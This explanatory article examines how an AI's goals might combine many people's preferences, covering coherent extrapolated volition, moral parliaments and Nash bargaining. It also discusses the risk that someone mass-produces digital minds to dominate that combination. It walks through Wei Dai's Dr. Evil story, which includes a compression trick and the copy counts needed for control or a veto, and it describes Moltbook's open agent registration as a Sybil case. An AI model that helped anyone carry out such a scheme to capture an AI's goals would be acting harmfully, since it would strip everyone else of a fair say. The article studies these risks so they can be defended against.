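# Creating digital minds to gain weight when preferences are combined into an AI's goals

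## Combining preferences into an AI's goals, and why the number of minds matters

Preference aggregation means combining the preferences of many individuals into a single goal or decision, as an election does. It also comes up in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems goals people would endorse. An AI able to reshape the world would have to act on somebody's wishes, and the worry is that its builders could give it their own. Some researchers propose that it serve the combined preferences of a great many people instead.

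Any proposal for combining preferences into an AI's goals needs a list of constituents, the beings whose preferences count. A constituent's weight is how much its preferences count in the combined result, as a share of the total. The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns many constituents' preferences into one goal or decision. Majority voting is one such rule. Other proposed rules include an imagined moral parliament, where delegates bargain and vote, and a formula for fair bargains from the mathematician John Nash.

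### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it holds the diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him.

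An AI following CEV would try to close that gap for everybody. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes that these improved versions of people share. Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example that nearly everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People would probably still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave that choice to them. Arbital also warns that CEV is far too hard a target for anyone's first advanced AI.

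For Yudkowsky, agreement depends on how strongly and clearly people hold a wish, as well as how many hold it. Agreement grows with every additional human who shares the wish and shrinks with every one who opposes it, but he allows that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%. He was tentative about these details, and in the same paper he doubted whether they belonged in the AI's starting procedure at all.

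He did want the programmers to settle at the start whose wishes to extrapolate. They begin with the billions of humans alive at the time, whose extrapolated wishes can then admit others. Chimpanzees are his example of a group that a majority might vote in on a later round. Arbital treats other mammals, the dead and alien intelligences in the same way. Including them from the outset would be hard to undo if it proved a mistake, and some of them might have preferences that humans would find appalling. If including them is right, the extrapolated humans can decide to do it. Starting with living people also has a political reason. They can object to the project, and "the people who are still alive" is what game theorists call a Schelling point, a boundary that everyone can find without negotiation. Small children and uncontacted tribes are included, partly because they will have to live in the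 resulting future.

A digital mind, meaning a mind that runs on computer hardware, would seem to start outside the group of "existing humans". But if a computer runs a faithful emulation of a living person's brain, it is not obvious that the emulation falls outside that group, or that a second emulation of the same person does.

Yudkowsky argues that everyone included should have equal weight, partly because nobody has earned more. The programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who happen to have the job, which doesn't entitle them to a larger vote. He also wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. Suppose that al-Qaeda's programmers were about to build it, and were cautious enough to take advice. An outsider would tell them to include the whole world and not only those who share their faith, and they would give the outsider the same advice. Both sides can accept a rule that names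 no one, even though they would reject each other's lists. He also rejects weighting people by wisdom or kindness, because someone has to define wisdom, and programmers who wrote in their own definition would be taking over the world by proxy.

A commenter on Arbital's page doubts that people would agree on equal weights as naturally as this suggests. A rich person might propose weight in proportion to present influence, a traditionalist equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children some weight for future generations. If the purpose is to prevent conflict, the obvious method is to give each party just enough influence to keep it from defecting. Equal weights would instead drastically cut the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. This is a serious objection to the argument that equal weights keep the peace.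 It is a weaker objection to the claim that nobody has earned a larger share, because that claim does not depend on who could cause trouble.

### How the list decides the shares

Giving every constituent equal weight doesn't fix anyone's share unless the list of constituents is also fixed. With ten constituents, each has a 10% share. If ten newcomers join who all want exactly what one of the original members wants, that member's side has eleven places out of twenty, or 55%, and each of the other nine falls from 10% to 5%, even though every constituent still has equal weight. In general, if one of *n* constituents gains *k* like-minded newcomers, that side's share rises from 1/*n* to (*k* + 1)/(*n* + *k*), which approaches 100% as *k* grows.

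More elaborate aggregation rules do not necessarily avoid the problem. In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi showed that, under certain assumptions, the best way to combine preferences is a weighted sum. Each individual has a utility function, which records as numbers how strongly they favor each outcome. The rule multiplies each function by a weight and adds the results. But as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, the theorem does not determine the weights. The scale of each utility function is also arbitrary. Doubling every number in one person's function changes none of that person's choices, but it doubles their influence on the sum.

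A rule of this kind therefore has to put everyone's preferences on a common scale first, and some methods do this by giving each agent an equal say. Shulman and Bostrom object that such methods might give a digital thermostat as much say as a complex mind. More importantly here, equalizing the scales stops anyone from gaining influence by having extremely strong desires, so the obvious remaining way to gain influence is to change the number of agents.

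### What is different about digital minds

Having children for political gain works badly. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) lists facts about human reproduction that explain why. A child takes nine months to gestate and fifteen to twenty years to mature. It has a mix of two parents' genes, its parents have limited control over its character, and it inherits none of their knowledge. These constraints need not apply to digital minds.

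One possible way to create a digital mind is whole brain emulation, or uploading. Technicians would scan a brain in enough detail to map its neurons and their connections, combine the map with a model of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a computer. Nobody can do this yet for a human brain. A digital mind might also be an AI with a quite different design.

Copying either kind takes no longer than copying its software. The copy is mature immediately and can start making copies of its own, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect that, given enough hardware, a population of AIs could double in minutes or hours. At one doubling an hour, a single mind would become about 8.6 billion after thirty-three hours, which is more than the number of humans alive. The main constraint is the cost of hardware, so adding constituents would cost money, though probably less over time. Shulman and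 Bostrom argue that manufacturers could keep adding computers as long as the minds on them earned enough to cover the cost, and that a digital mind would probably cost far less to sustain than a human body.

Digital minds could also run at different speeds. Computer components switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience about 17 minutes in each second of clock time. Running faster doesn't increase the number of minds, but it could increase a mind's weight if the aggregation rule counts time lived. Some people may want such a rule. Bostrom and Yudkowsky formulate, without defending it, a principle that the felt duration of an experience, rather than its duration in clock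 time, is the one that counts morally. Under a rule based on that principle, one fast mind could weigh as much as a thousand slow ones.

A builder could also choose what a digital mind wants. Shulman and Bostrom give the examples of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars and one that wants someone to press a particular red button at least once. They add that the builder may have no neutral option, because a programmer has to train the system on some objective, whereas parents can leave their child's character to nature.

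These properties give two ways of adding supporters. A copy of an existing mind begins with all of the original's preferences, but may drift away from them as its experiences differ. A designed constituent is a new being whose preferences its creator chose. Unlike copying, design can produce support for a view that no mind held before. Copies would also be easier for an outsider to detect because they look alike, at least at first, while designed constituents might have different memories, tastes and temperaments, and agree only on the one question their creator cares about.

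Digital minds could also be hard to count. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or a second instance of the same one. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) imagine artificial persons that can split into any number of exact copies at will and later merge.

### Present status and forecasts

No AI system can vote today. Under current US law AI systems are not legal persons, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains, and four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have passed laws to keep it that way. Other legislatures have considered similar bills, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The AI Frontiers commentary opposes these bans as premature but grants that a single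 company could create very large numbers of digital "persons" with the right to vote. It suggests that a narrow ban on AI voting would address that danger better than a ban on every kind of legal status.

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether AI systems should ever be persons. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, say they should not. They think that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that almost any rights for AI would start a slide toward human disempowerment. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar follow John Rawls, for whom a person is a being capable of a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They argue that today's systems do not meet this standard, but that a future system built to have both capacities would be entitled to full political enfranchisement even if it felt nothing. Partly because such a system could split and merge, they do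 not conclude that human rights should carry over to it unchanged.

How soon the question might become practical is a matter of guesswork, though at least it is guesswork that somebody has collected. In February and March 2025 Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey used a narrower definition than the one above: a digital mind had to be capable of subjective experience, and its capacity for welfare had to be at least roughly human. The median respondent thought it 90% likely that such minds are possible in principle, and gave these probabilities that someone would have created one by a given year:

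| By the end of | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Respondents then assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created no later than 2040. On that assumption, the median forecast was that within five years digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. A smaller number of minds with larger capacities could reach the same total, so this is not a forecast of a billion voters. Still, the forecast suggests that many of these experts expect growth much too fast for institutions that revise their electoral rolls every few years. They also expected public support for full civil rights for digital minds to remain limited in the first decade.

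Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important. They point to a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which AI researchers and members of the US public both gave 2050 as the median year for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience. The agreement is mildly reassuring about the sample but does little to support the forecasts, since no one has a record of correctly predicting when machines will become conscious.

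### Three standards for a fair rule

Most people who want an AI to serve everyone would probably want the aggregation rule to meet three conditions. The first is that each person counts equally. This principle underlies CEV's equal weights and "one person, one vote", and it rules out giving anyone more weight for being rich, wise or close to the project.

The next standard concerns which beings are entitled to that equality. Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed two principles, which Shulman and Bostrom later took up when discussing digital minds. Substrate non-discrimination holds that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or silicon. Ontogeny non-discrimination holds that they also have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence. The argument for the first is that a being's material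 matters no more in itself than skin color does. For the second, Bostrom and Yudkowsky appeal to what people already accept about children. A child born after in vitro fertilization has the same status as any other, and even opponents of human cloning generally agree that a cloned child would too.

Neither principle implies that any computer is conscious, and both apply only when function and experience are the same, so they settle little about minds very unlike ours. They also concern moral status, which is not the same as a vote. Parents owe their own child things they do not owe an identical child elsewhere, yet the two children have equal moral status. Someone could therefore accept both principles and still argue that the preferences of two beings with equal status should sometimes get different weight, but they would need a reason other than what the beings are made of or where they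 came from.

Finally, nobody should gain more weight in an AI's goals by creating digital minds whose preferences will be counted. Human societies have had little need for a written rule against creating people to gain influence, because slow and unpredictable reproduction has mostly prevented it. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could duplicate themselves at will, they would amend their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".

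Each standard is easy to accept alone, but they are hard to satisfy together once copying is cheap. Suppose a citizen pays for a million exact emulations of herself, all conscious in the same way she is. Non-discrimination gives each emulation the same status as any human. Equal counting then gives each a full share, so she has bought a million supporters. If the aggregation rule gives the emulations nothing because of how they came into existence, it needs further justification to avoid discriminating by origin. If it makes them divide a single share, each counts for about a millionth as much as her neighbor. The central question is whether any aggregation rule can meet all three standards.

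## Copying a mind to outvote everyone else

### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

The best-known illustration of the problem is *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a very short 2010 story by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about decision theory and AI. The story is set in 2045, when a villain named Dr. Evil is losing the race to build the first machine intelligence. The leader is the Singularity Institute, a real organization that Yudkowsky helped found, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its AI is in final testing and will start carrying out CEV in a week. Dr. Evil can scan a brain and emulate it on a computer, but his emulations run too slowly to help him catch up.

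He then realizes that he may not have to. CEV gives all humans equal weight, and he reasons that an uploaded human must still count as human. If he uploads himself and makes a trillion copies, everyone else together will have less than 1% of the weight, which he finds acceptable. But he only has room to store a few hundred uploads.

Dr. Evil solves this with compression. A trillion identical files take up hardly more space than one, because the computer can store the file once and record how many there are. But the AI might treat identical copies as a single person, so he gives each copy a different experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still have almost everything in common, so a trillion of them just fit. He then waits for CEV to begin.

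A trillion copies would leave the world's 8 billion other people with about 0.8% of the weight (8 billion out of 1,008 billion). Dr. Evil could win a majority vote with far fewer, because about 8 billion copies would give him half the weight. The other 992 billion would raise his share to 99.2%.

Storing one complete emulation and recording only how each copy differs from it is more feasible than it sounds. Suppose one emulation takes up a petabyte (a million gigabytes) and Dr. Evil has room for 300. After storing one complete copy, he would have about 300 kilobytes left to record what makes each of the trillion different, which is enough for a small photograph. He could probably manage with less, because a forty-digit binary number has more than a trillion possible values, so each copy could just remember seeing a different serial number.

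The archive's obvious weakness is that nobody in it is thinking. The copies could live separate lives only if someone supplied an enormous amount of computing power. If the AI counts people who could exist given enough hardware, it should also count the possible copies of everybody else, and then Dr. Evil loses his advantage. People in comas keep their rights, though, and *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) compares surviving as an emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma. A stored emulation of someone whose body has died might therefore have a strong claim to be counted. It is harder to believe that every one of a trillion near-duplicates, each awake for a moment, has such a claim. But counting only running minds would just make the plan more expensive, since a rich enough villain could pay to run the copies.

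### Four premises

Dr. Evil's plan relies on four premises, and they do not depend on anything peculiar to CEV:

1. Some digital minds qualify as constituents.
2. Every constituent has equal weight.
3. Creating digital minds is cheap, and nobody restricts it.
4. Copies have the same preferences as the original.

If all four are true, weight goes to whoever pays for copies. Suppose we start with *n* people and each copy costs *c*. One person spends *s* on copies, and everyone together (including her) spends *S*. She and her copies then make up 1 + *s*/*c* of the *n* + *S*/*c* minds, so their share of the weight is (*c* + *s*)/(*nc* + *S*). As *c* approaches zero, this share approaches *s*/*S*, her fraction of the total spending, and anyone who spends nothing ends up with almost no weight. If a copy costs a dollar and nobody else buys any, half the weight in a world of 8 billion people would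 cost about $8 billion.

If other people are buying copies too, most of the money may be wasted. Suppose that ten people compete for control of something worth $100, that copies cost next to nothing each, and that someone with a tenth of the weight gets a tenth of the value. Under a standard economic model of such contests, which goes back to Gordon Tullock, each person will spend $9. Together they spend $90, and each gets a share worth $10, the same as if nobody had bought any copies. None of them can gain by stopping alone, because they would save $9 and lose $10.

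### The trilemma

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, apply similar reasoning to elections. They imagine that some digital minds have the vote, either because humans thought this was right or because a large population of capable digital minds had enough political influence to get it. Copying could then swamp the human electorate. A democracy would have three options:

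- It could deny equal votes to some persons, including digital minds equivalent to humans in how they function and what they experience.
- It could restrict the creation of new persons who would qualify to vote.
- It could let voting power depend on people's ability and willingness to pay for extra voters.

They object to letting votes follow spending because it wastes resources and sidelines people who are poor or unwilling to buy votes. Shareholders' votes usually do depend on how many shares they bought, but shareholders who dislike the result can sell their shares and leave, whereas nobody could leave a world run by a superintelligent AI. Bostrom and colleagues don't formally choose among the options, but one goal they recommend is to coordinate decisions about creating new beings, partly to prevent this kind of political damage. The later paper by Bostrom and Shulman drops the spending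 option. Once it is possible to mass-produce minds that "reliably support any cause", they write, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate their production.

Most of the options correspond to a premise of the argument. Denying equal votes means rejecting either the premise that digital minds qualify as constituents or the premise that all constituents have equal weight. Restricting creation makes it false that anyone can make copies freely. Letting votes follow spending means accepting the conclusion. No option corresponds to the premise that copies want what the original wants, because a society can't make that false by law, though it may be false anyway.

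The trilemma is worse for an AI's goals than for a parliament. If voters see one citizen's copies filling the electoral rolls, they can change the rules before the next election, provided the copies don't yet have a majority. If an AI combines everyone's preferences only once and then acts on the result, there might be no chance to correct it, even if Dr. Evil fooled the system only briefly.

### Keeping digital minds off the list

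The simplest way to stop someone from copying a mind to outvote everyone else is to say that no digital mind's preferences count. Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech to AI scientists on October 30, called machines instruments and not persons. Quoting his own encyclical, he said that AI systems have no experiences and no body, don't feel joy or pain, don't mature through relationships, and don't know from the inside what love or responsibility is. He also warned that giving them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed to deal with a faceless entity.

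The four US state laws against AI personhood take a similar position. Idaho's dates from 2022, North Dakota's from 2023 and Utah's from 2024, according to The Regulatory Review. Tennessee's followed in April 2026. According to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, the Tennessee law excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state code. More states may follow, though perhaps not soon. Ohio has a bill pending, but Trau (2026) reported in November, in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, that the state was unlikely to pass any AI regulation before its December deadline. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill that would keep AI from being considered a person and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026) in *Proposed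 Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

These laws do not settle whose preferences an AI should serve, because its designers could count beings who are not legal persons or leave out some who are. But if they adopted Tennessee's definition, Dr. Evil's archive would get no weight, since a brain emulation is a program running on a machine.

That is also the definition's flaw. Suppose a woman with a fatal illness has her brain scanned, and one emulation of her wakes up after she dies. It remembers her childhood and recognizes her children. She has not multiplied herself, and nobody is trying to gain influence through her, yet the definition removes her from the list. Leo's reasons do not fit her case very well either. She no longer has a body, but her character did mature through relationships, and she remembers feeling joy and pain. His point about responsibility concerns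 companies that might hide behind their products, whereas she could answer for her own actions.

Whether she feels anything now is a separate question, and people disagree about it. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious. The principles of non-discrimination that Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed would then give her the same moral status as any other human. Some philosophers think that moral status depends partly on relationships, but the version of this view that Bostrom and Shulman cite, from the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, would not exclude a trillion strangers in an archive. In her version, relationships can only raise a being's status. Certain psychological capacities are enough for moral status on their own, and a faithful emulation of a human would have them.

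So the case for excluding digital minds is much stronger for today's chatbots than for emulated people. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires a living brain can still exclude both. For everyone else, one emulation that deserves to be included is enough for Dr. Evil to start his plan.

### Equal status without equal weight

One can accept the woman's emulation and still refuse to give each of Dr. Evil's copies full weight. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively offer a practical reason. If someone mass-produces copies illegally, the law might give those copies less political power than similar minds created in another way, to discourage the practice and contain the damage. This treats beings differently because of their origin, but the justification is the incentive that the rule creates, which doesn't imply that the copies matter less.

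Such limits could, for example, count near-duplicates as one mind or divide the creator's original weight among them. Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about societies of emulated people, suggests giving more votes to digital minds that run on faster computers. His rule would give Dr. Evil's stored copies no votes and would also stop people from gaining votes by running crowds of slow, cheap copies. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that it would favor minds who can afford fast hardware or whose jobs require it.

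A more radical answer is to stop counting people and have the AI serve its builders' own extrapolated wishes, which presumably include a wish that others get what they want. This blocks the attack, because an archive of Dr. Evils has no effect if the builders don't care about it. Some people argue that the result would differ little from CEV anyway if the builders are as fair-minded as they believe. But everyone else would have to trust that they are, and rival groups would again have a reason to fight over who builds the AI.

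### Whether "coherent" protects the minority

Defenders of CEV can also point out that it is not a majority vote, and that a strong wish held by a few people may cancel a weak one held by many. Dr. Evil wants to rule the world and nearly everyone else wants him not to, so perhaps the AI would find no agreement and take no action on the matter.

How much copying helps depends on how much weight the number of minds gets. A crude model multiplies the number of people who hold a wish by how strongly each one holds it. In Yudkowsky's example, 10% of humanity can cancel the wish of 60% only if each person in the minority feels six times as strongly. The story has 125 copies of Dr. Evil for every human, so to cancel the copies' wish, each human would have to oppose it 125 times as strongly as each copy holds it. There is no reason to think the copies' desire is weak or muddled.

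The designers could instead require near-unanimity, so that even 0.8% of the constituents can block a proposal. Dr. Evil's copies could not then impose his rule, but they could block anything he dislikes, including any attempt by the AI to stop his other projects. Because he was about to lose the race, even an AI that does nothing would be a large improvement for him. He would also need far fewer copies for a veto than for control. If 1% of the constituents can block a proposal, about 81 million copies are enough.

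### How cheap is another name on the list?

Nobody can copy a human mind, so the cost of doing it is unknown, but it is easier to study how easily someone can add names to a list that nobody checks. Moltbook, a social network that became popular in early 2026, lets AI agents post, comment and vote on each other's posts. The cloud security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone on the internet. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site didn't limit how fast someone could register agents, so a short program could have added millions. It also couldn't tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script.

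Computer scientists call this kind of deception, in which one party poses as many, a Sybil attack. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) cite Moltbook as evidence that people already fabricate agent identities. They warn that such attacks can overwhelm any process that treats the number of agents as a signal.

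Moltbook's 1.5 million accounts should not be counted as 1.5 million new constituents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 agents, or 12% of those registered, had posted or commented during the period it covers. Even the active agents may have had few preferences of their own. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that the human who sets up an agent writes files specifying its beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some owners leave it more freedom than others. Moltbook is therefore evidence that people will quickly inflate a headcount when doing so takes little effort, but not that minds with moral claims are easy to make.

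The difference also matters for the remedy. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each human a single verified credential and tying every agent to the human behind it, so that a reputation system can disregard a hundred endorsements that all come from one person. That seems fair for Moltbook, where ignoring surplus accounts silences nobody, but it is not obviously fair to emulated people. If each copy of Dr. Evil is a person, there is no single human behind the copies, and a system that issues one credential per person has to issue a trillion. Checking identities would stop Dr. Evil only if he were lying about how many people there are, and he may not be.

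### Whether the copies want the same thing

Dr. Evil wants to rule the world. If he copies himself until there are a trillion of him, each will want to be the ruler, and at most one of them can be. Copying doesn't unite their votes, because each copy wants a different person, himself, to rule.

If everyone wanted only a bigger share of the world's resources, copying would backfire. If the AI divides the resources equally among all constituents, copying shrinks Dr. Evil's share from about one part in 8 billion to one part in 1,008 billion, which is 126 times less. The copies together hold 99.2% of the resources, but that is good for him only if he cares what happens to them.

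This is only partly reassuring. The copies have the same tastes, and each would probably prefer a world run by some Dr. Evil to one run by ordinary people, so they might agree to choose the ruler by lottery. More importantly, many people want things that are not about themselves. Someone who wants the whole world to follow his religion has exactly the same goal as each of his copies, and none of them cares which copy achieves it. Copying is therefore more useful to a zealot than to an egoist, and a zealot may be a better example for the story than Dr. Evil.

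A copy that lives for years among other people may also come to disagree with the original, as identical twins do. Dr. Evil avoids this by storing his copies almost as soon as he makes them, but this weakens their claim to be separate people. If he lets them live long enough to be clearly distinct, he risks losing their support.

A more hopeful reply is that under CEV's extrapolation, the AI is supposed to follow the wishes of a wiser Dr. Evil, who might be ashamed of the plan and want the AI to undo it. A safe design can't depend on this, because some people may stay cruel however much they learn and reflect. And if extrapolation did bring everyone to the same conclusions, the weights would hardly matter and there would be little need to consult 8 billion people. Equal weights matter for the disagreements that remain after extrapolation, where Dr. Evil would have 99.2% of the total weight.

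Copying also makes mistakes in the extrapolation more dangerous. If the AI misjudges what one ordinary person would want, the error affects one set of preferences in 8 billion, and errors about different people may partly cancel out. If it misjudges Dr. Evil, it probably makes the same error about all trillion copies.

### Whether a trillion copies would deserve to win

Some people deny that anything has gone wrong. If the copies really are a trillion conscious people, then humans are a small minority, and it is right for the AI to give the majority what it wants. On this view, Dr. Evil's copies together form a kind of utility monster, Robert Nozick's term for a being who gains so much from resources that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. The result may be awful for humans, but the problem would be that minds are so easy to create, and the AI would still be right to count them.

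Counting the copies' preferences deserves serious consideration, partly because democracies already accept something similar. Bostrom and colleagues note that a group of ordinary citizens could take over an electorate in the same way, though more slowly, if it kept its values stable and had many children. Few people would say that those children should lose their votes because their parents hoped to win elections. Anyone who would treat the copies differently has to explain why speed matters, or why earlier population growth was legitimate and Dr. Evil's is not.

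But the number of people who exist doesn't by itself settle who should decide. Dr. Evil could also have increased his share by killing everyone who disagreed with him, and few people would think the survivors' wishes were then a fair basis for the AI's goals. The comparison is imperfect, because murder removes people with claims and copying adds them, but it shows that an accurate count of the people who exist when preferences are combined can still be the wrong one to use.

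The copies' claim to decent treatment is also different from a claim to set the AI's goals. If they are conscious, it would be wrong to torture them, and it might be wrong to leave them in storage forever. But an AI could give them good lives without giving them 99.2% of the say over everyone else's lives. This answer is weaker the more the copies' lives depend on the AI's goals, and in the story they depend on them completely.

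A better reply is that the copies may share responsibility for the cheating, since each remembers being Dr. Evil and deciding to do it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that we hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and they suggest that closely related AI instances might share rights and responsibilities in the same way. If so, the copies are unlike the children in a large family, who had no part in their parents' plans. Refusing the copies extra weight would only deny them the proceeds of a plan they remember making, without punishing anyone innocent.

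This reply works only if the original was trying to cheat. Suppose a scientist who has never heard of CEV copies herself a trillion times to work on a hard problem. Each copy tests a different hypothesis, and she plans to merge them all when one finds the answer. The AI happens to begin its count while they are all awake. She isn't trying to influence the count, and her copies are running and thinking, so they have a better claim to be counted than those in Dr. Evil's archive. But they would leave the rest of humanity with the same 0.8%.

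## Extra constituents in moral parliaments and Nash bargaining

Majority voting gives the larger side everything, so a single extra copy can decide the outcome. Other aggregation rules aim for compromise. In a moral parliament, delegates bargain before they vote, and in Nash bargaining, the parties look for an outcome from which everyone gains. A side that is only slightly larger can't take everything under such rules, which makes them harder to exploit by copying. How much harder depends mostly on whether the two sides have a good compromise available.

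### Two ways to fill a moral parliament

Philosophers designed the moral parliament for a different problem, how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. A person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be right. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what they decide.

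For example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, which she would enjoy most, linguine with clams, and lentil curry, which she would enjoy least. Of her 100 delegates, 40 think only human welfare matters, 30 think pigs matter but clams don't, 10 think all animals matter, and 20 follow a rule against eating pork. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie and ten strongly oppose the clams. Few delegates rank the curry first, but nobody minds it much, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose it.

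Copying people does not directly change the seats in a parliament like Kira's. A trillion copies of a zealot don't make his religion more likely to be true. Their agreement isn't good evidence for it either, because they did not reach their view independently.

Copying could still matter indirectly, because some theories take the number of beings into account. Utilitarian delegates want whatever produces the most welfare, which in a world with a trillion copies will usually be whatever is good for the copies. But if utilitarians hold 30 of the 100 seats, the other 70 delegates don't have to vote with them.

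The choice of whose credences to use is a more serious weakness. If the AI uses its builders' credences, copying constituents doesn't change how many seats each view gets, but the builders have a lot of power. If it averages the credences of all constituents, anyone can move the average by adding constituents who agree with them.

A parliament based on credence therefore resists copying mainly because it doesn't represent constituents. Someone who wants an AI to serve everybody's preferences would more naturally give each group seats in proportion to its size, and then a group could gain seats by copying its members. Suppose 60 constituents want to leave Mars untouched and 40 want to settle it. If each of the 40 makes one copy, their group grows to 80 out of 140, and its share of the seats rises from 40% to 57%.

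### Splitting a theory into variants

A moral theory can also be split into many versions. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who gives 10% probability to egoism and divides the other 90% equally among ten slightly different versions of utilitarianism. If she follows the theory she finds most probable, egoism wins by 10% to 9%, even though she is 90% sure that it is false.

Dividing utilitarianism into ten versions makes no difference in the parliament. It has 90 delegates whether they form one party of 90 or ten parties of nine, and if all ten versions recommend the same action, all 90 will vote for it.

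The parliament can handle variants of a theory easily because credences have to add up to 100%, so ten versions of utilitarianism share the credence that utilitarianism had before. In a parliament that allocates votes by the number of constituents, a new constituent adds a whole vote and the original keeps its own. Copies would be as harmless as variants if they had to share the original's vote.

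### Voting by lottery

Newberry and Ord don't want the largest party to dictate every decision, so they recommend proportional-chances voting. Each delegate votes for one option, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

A lottery makes the effect of copying more gradual. When the settlers double their numbers, their chance of winning rises from 40% to 57% under a lottery, compared with 0% to 100% under majority rule. But a lottery also gives people a reason to copy themselves even when they can't make enough copies to win a majority. Suppose one person in a group of 100 wants to rule the other 99, and she makes 49 copies that support her. She now has 50 of the 149 votes, which would give her a 34% chance of total control under a lottery and no chance under majority rule.

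The lottery's main attraction is that it encourages compromise. Suppose the delegates could also agree to settle one hemisphere of Mars and leave the other alone, and that each side considers this 70% as good as getting its way completely. At first the settlers have a 40% chance of winning and the preservers 60%, so both prefer the compromise to the lottery. After the settlers double, the chances are 57% and 43%. Both sides still prefer the compromise, so the extra settlers don't change the outcome.

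The settlers would do better to refuse the compromise only if they had more than 70% of the votes. Against 60 preservers, they would need 141 members, so they would have to make 101 copies. Winning a majority vote would take only 21. This protection is weaker if the delegates can move the boundary, because a larger group can use its better odds to ask for more of the planet.

Because a real lottery might pick an option that almost nobody supports, Newberry and Ord suppose that the delegates only believe there will be a lottery, while in fact the option with the most votes wins. This works for imaginary delegates, but Newberry and Ord admit that the members of a real parliament would notice. If the delegates are actual people and digital minds who know the rules, the settlers know that 57% of the votes will win them the whole planet, so they have no reason to accept half. The designers would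 have to hold a real lottery and accept that it will sometimes pick an option with little support.

### Nash's formula

Nash proposed his formula for fair bargains in 1950. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains in utility. Each party's gain is measured from the disagreement point, which is what the parties get if they reach no agreement. If any party gains nothing, the product is zero, so under the solution every party gains whenever that is possible.

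Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- It leaves no outcome available that would be better for everyone.
- It gives the same to parties in identical positions.
- It doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utility function.
- Its result stays the same if the parties lose an option they would not have chosen anyway.

In the weighted version, we raise each party's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies this version to the problem that the moral parliament addresses, with moral theories as the parties and credences in them as the weights.

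To see what copying does, let *x* be the fraction of Mars that people settle. Party A wants *x* to be as high as possible and Party B wants it low, so their utilities are *x* and 1 − *x*. If they don't agree, both get zero, perhaps because they fight over the planet and ruin it. With one A and one B, the product of their utilities is *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 1/2.

Now suppose there are *n* identical A's, counting the original. Each of them gains *x*, so the product is *x*ⁿ(1 − *x*). Increasing *x* raises each A's gain and lowers B's, and the product is largest when *n*/*x* = 1/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = *n*/(*n* + 1). Nine A's therefore get 90% of the planet settled.

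The table compares this with other rules.

| Number of A's facing one B | Majority vote | Largest total utility | Nash, full weight for each A | Nash, one weight shared by all A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tie | tie | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| 99 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 50% |

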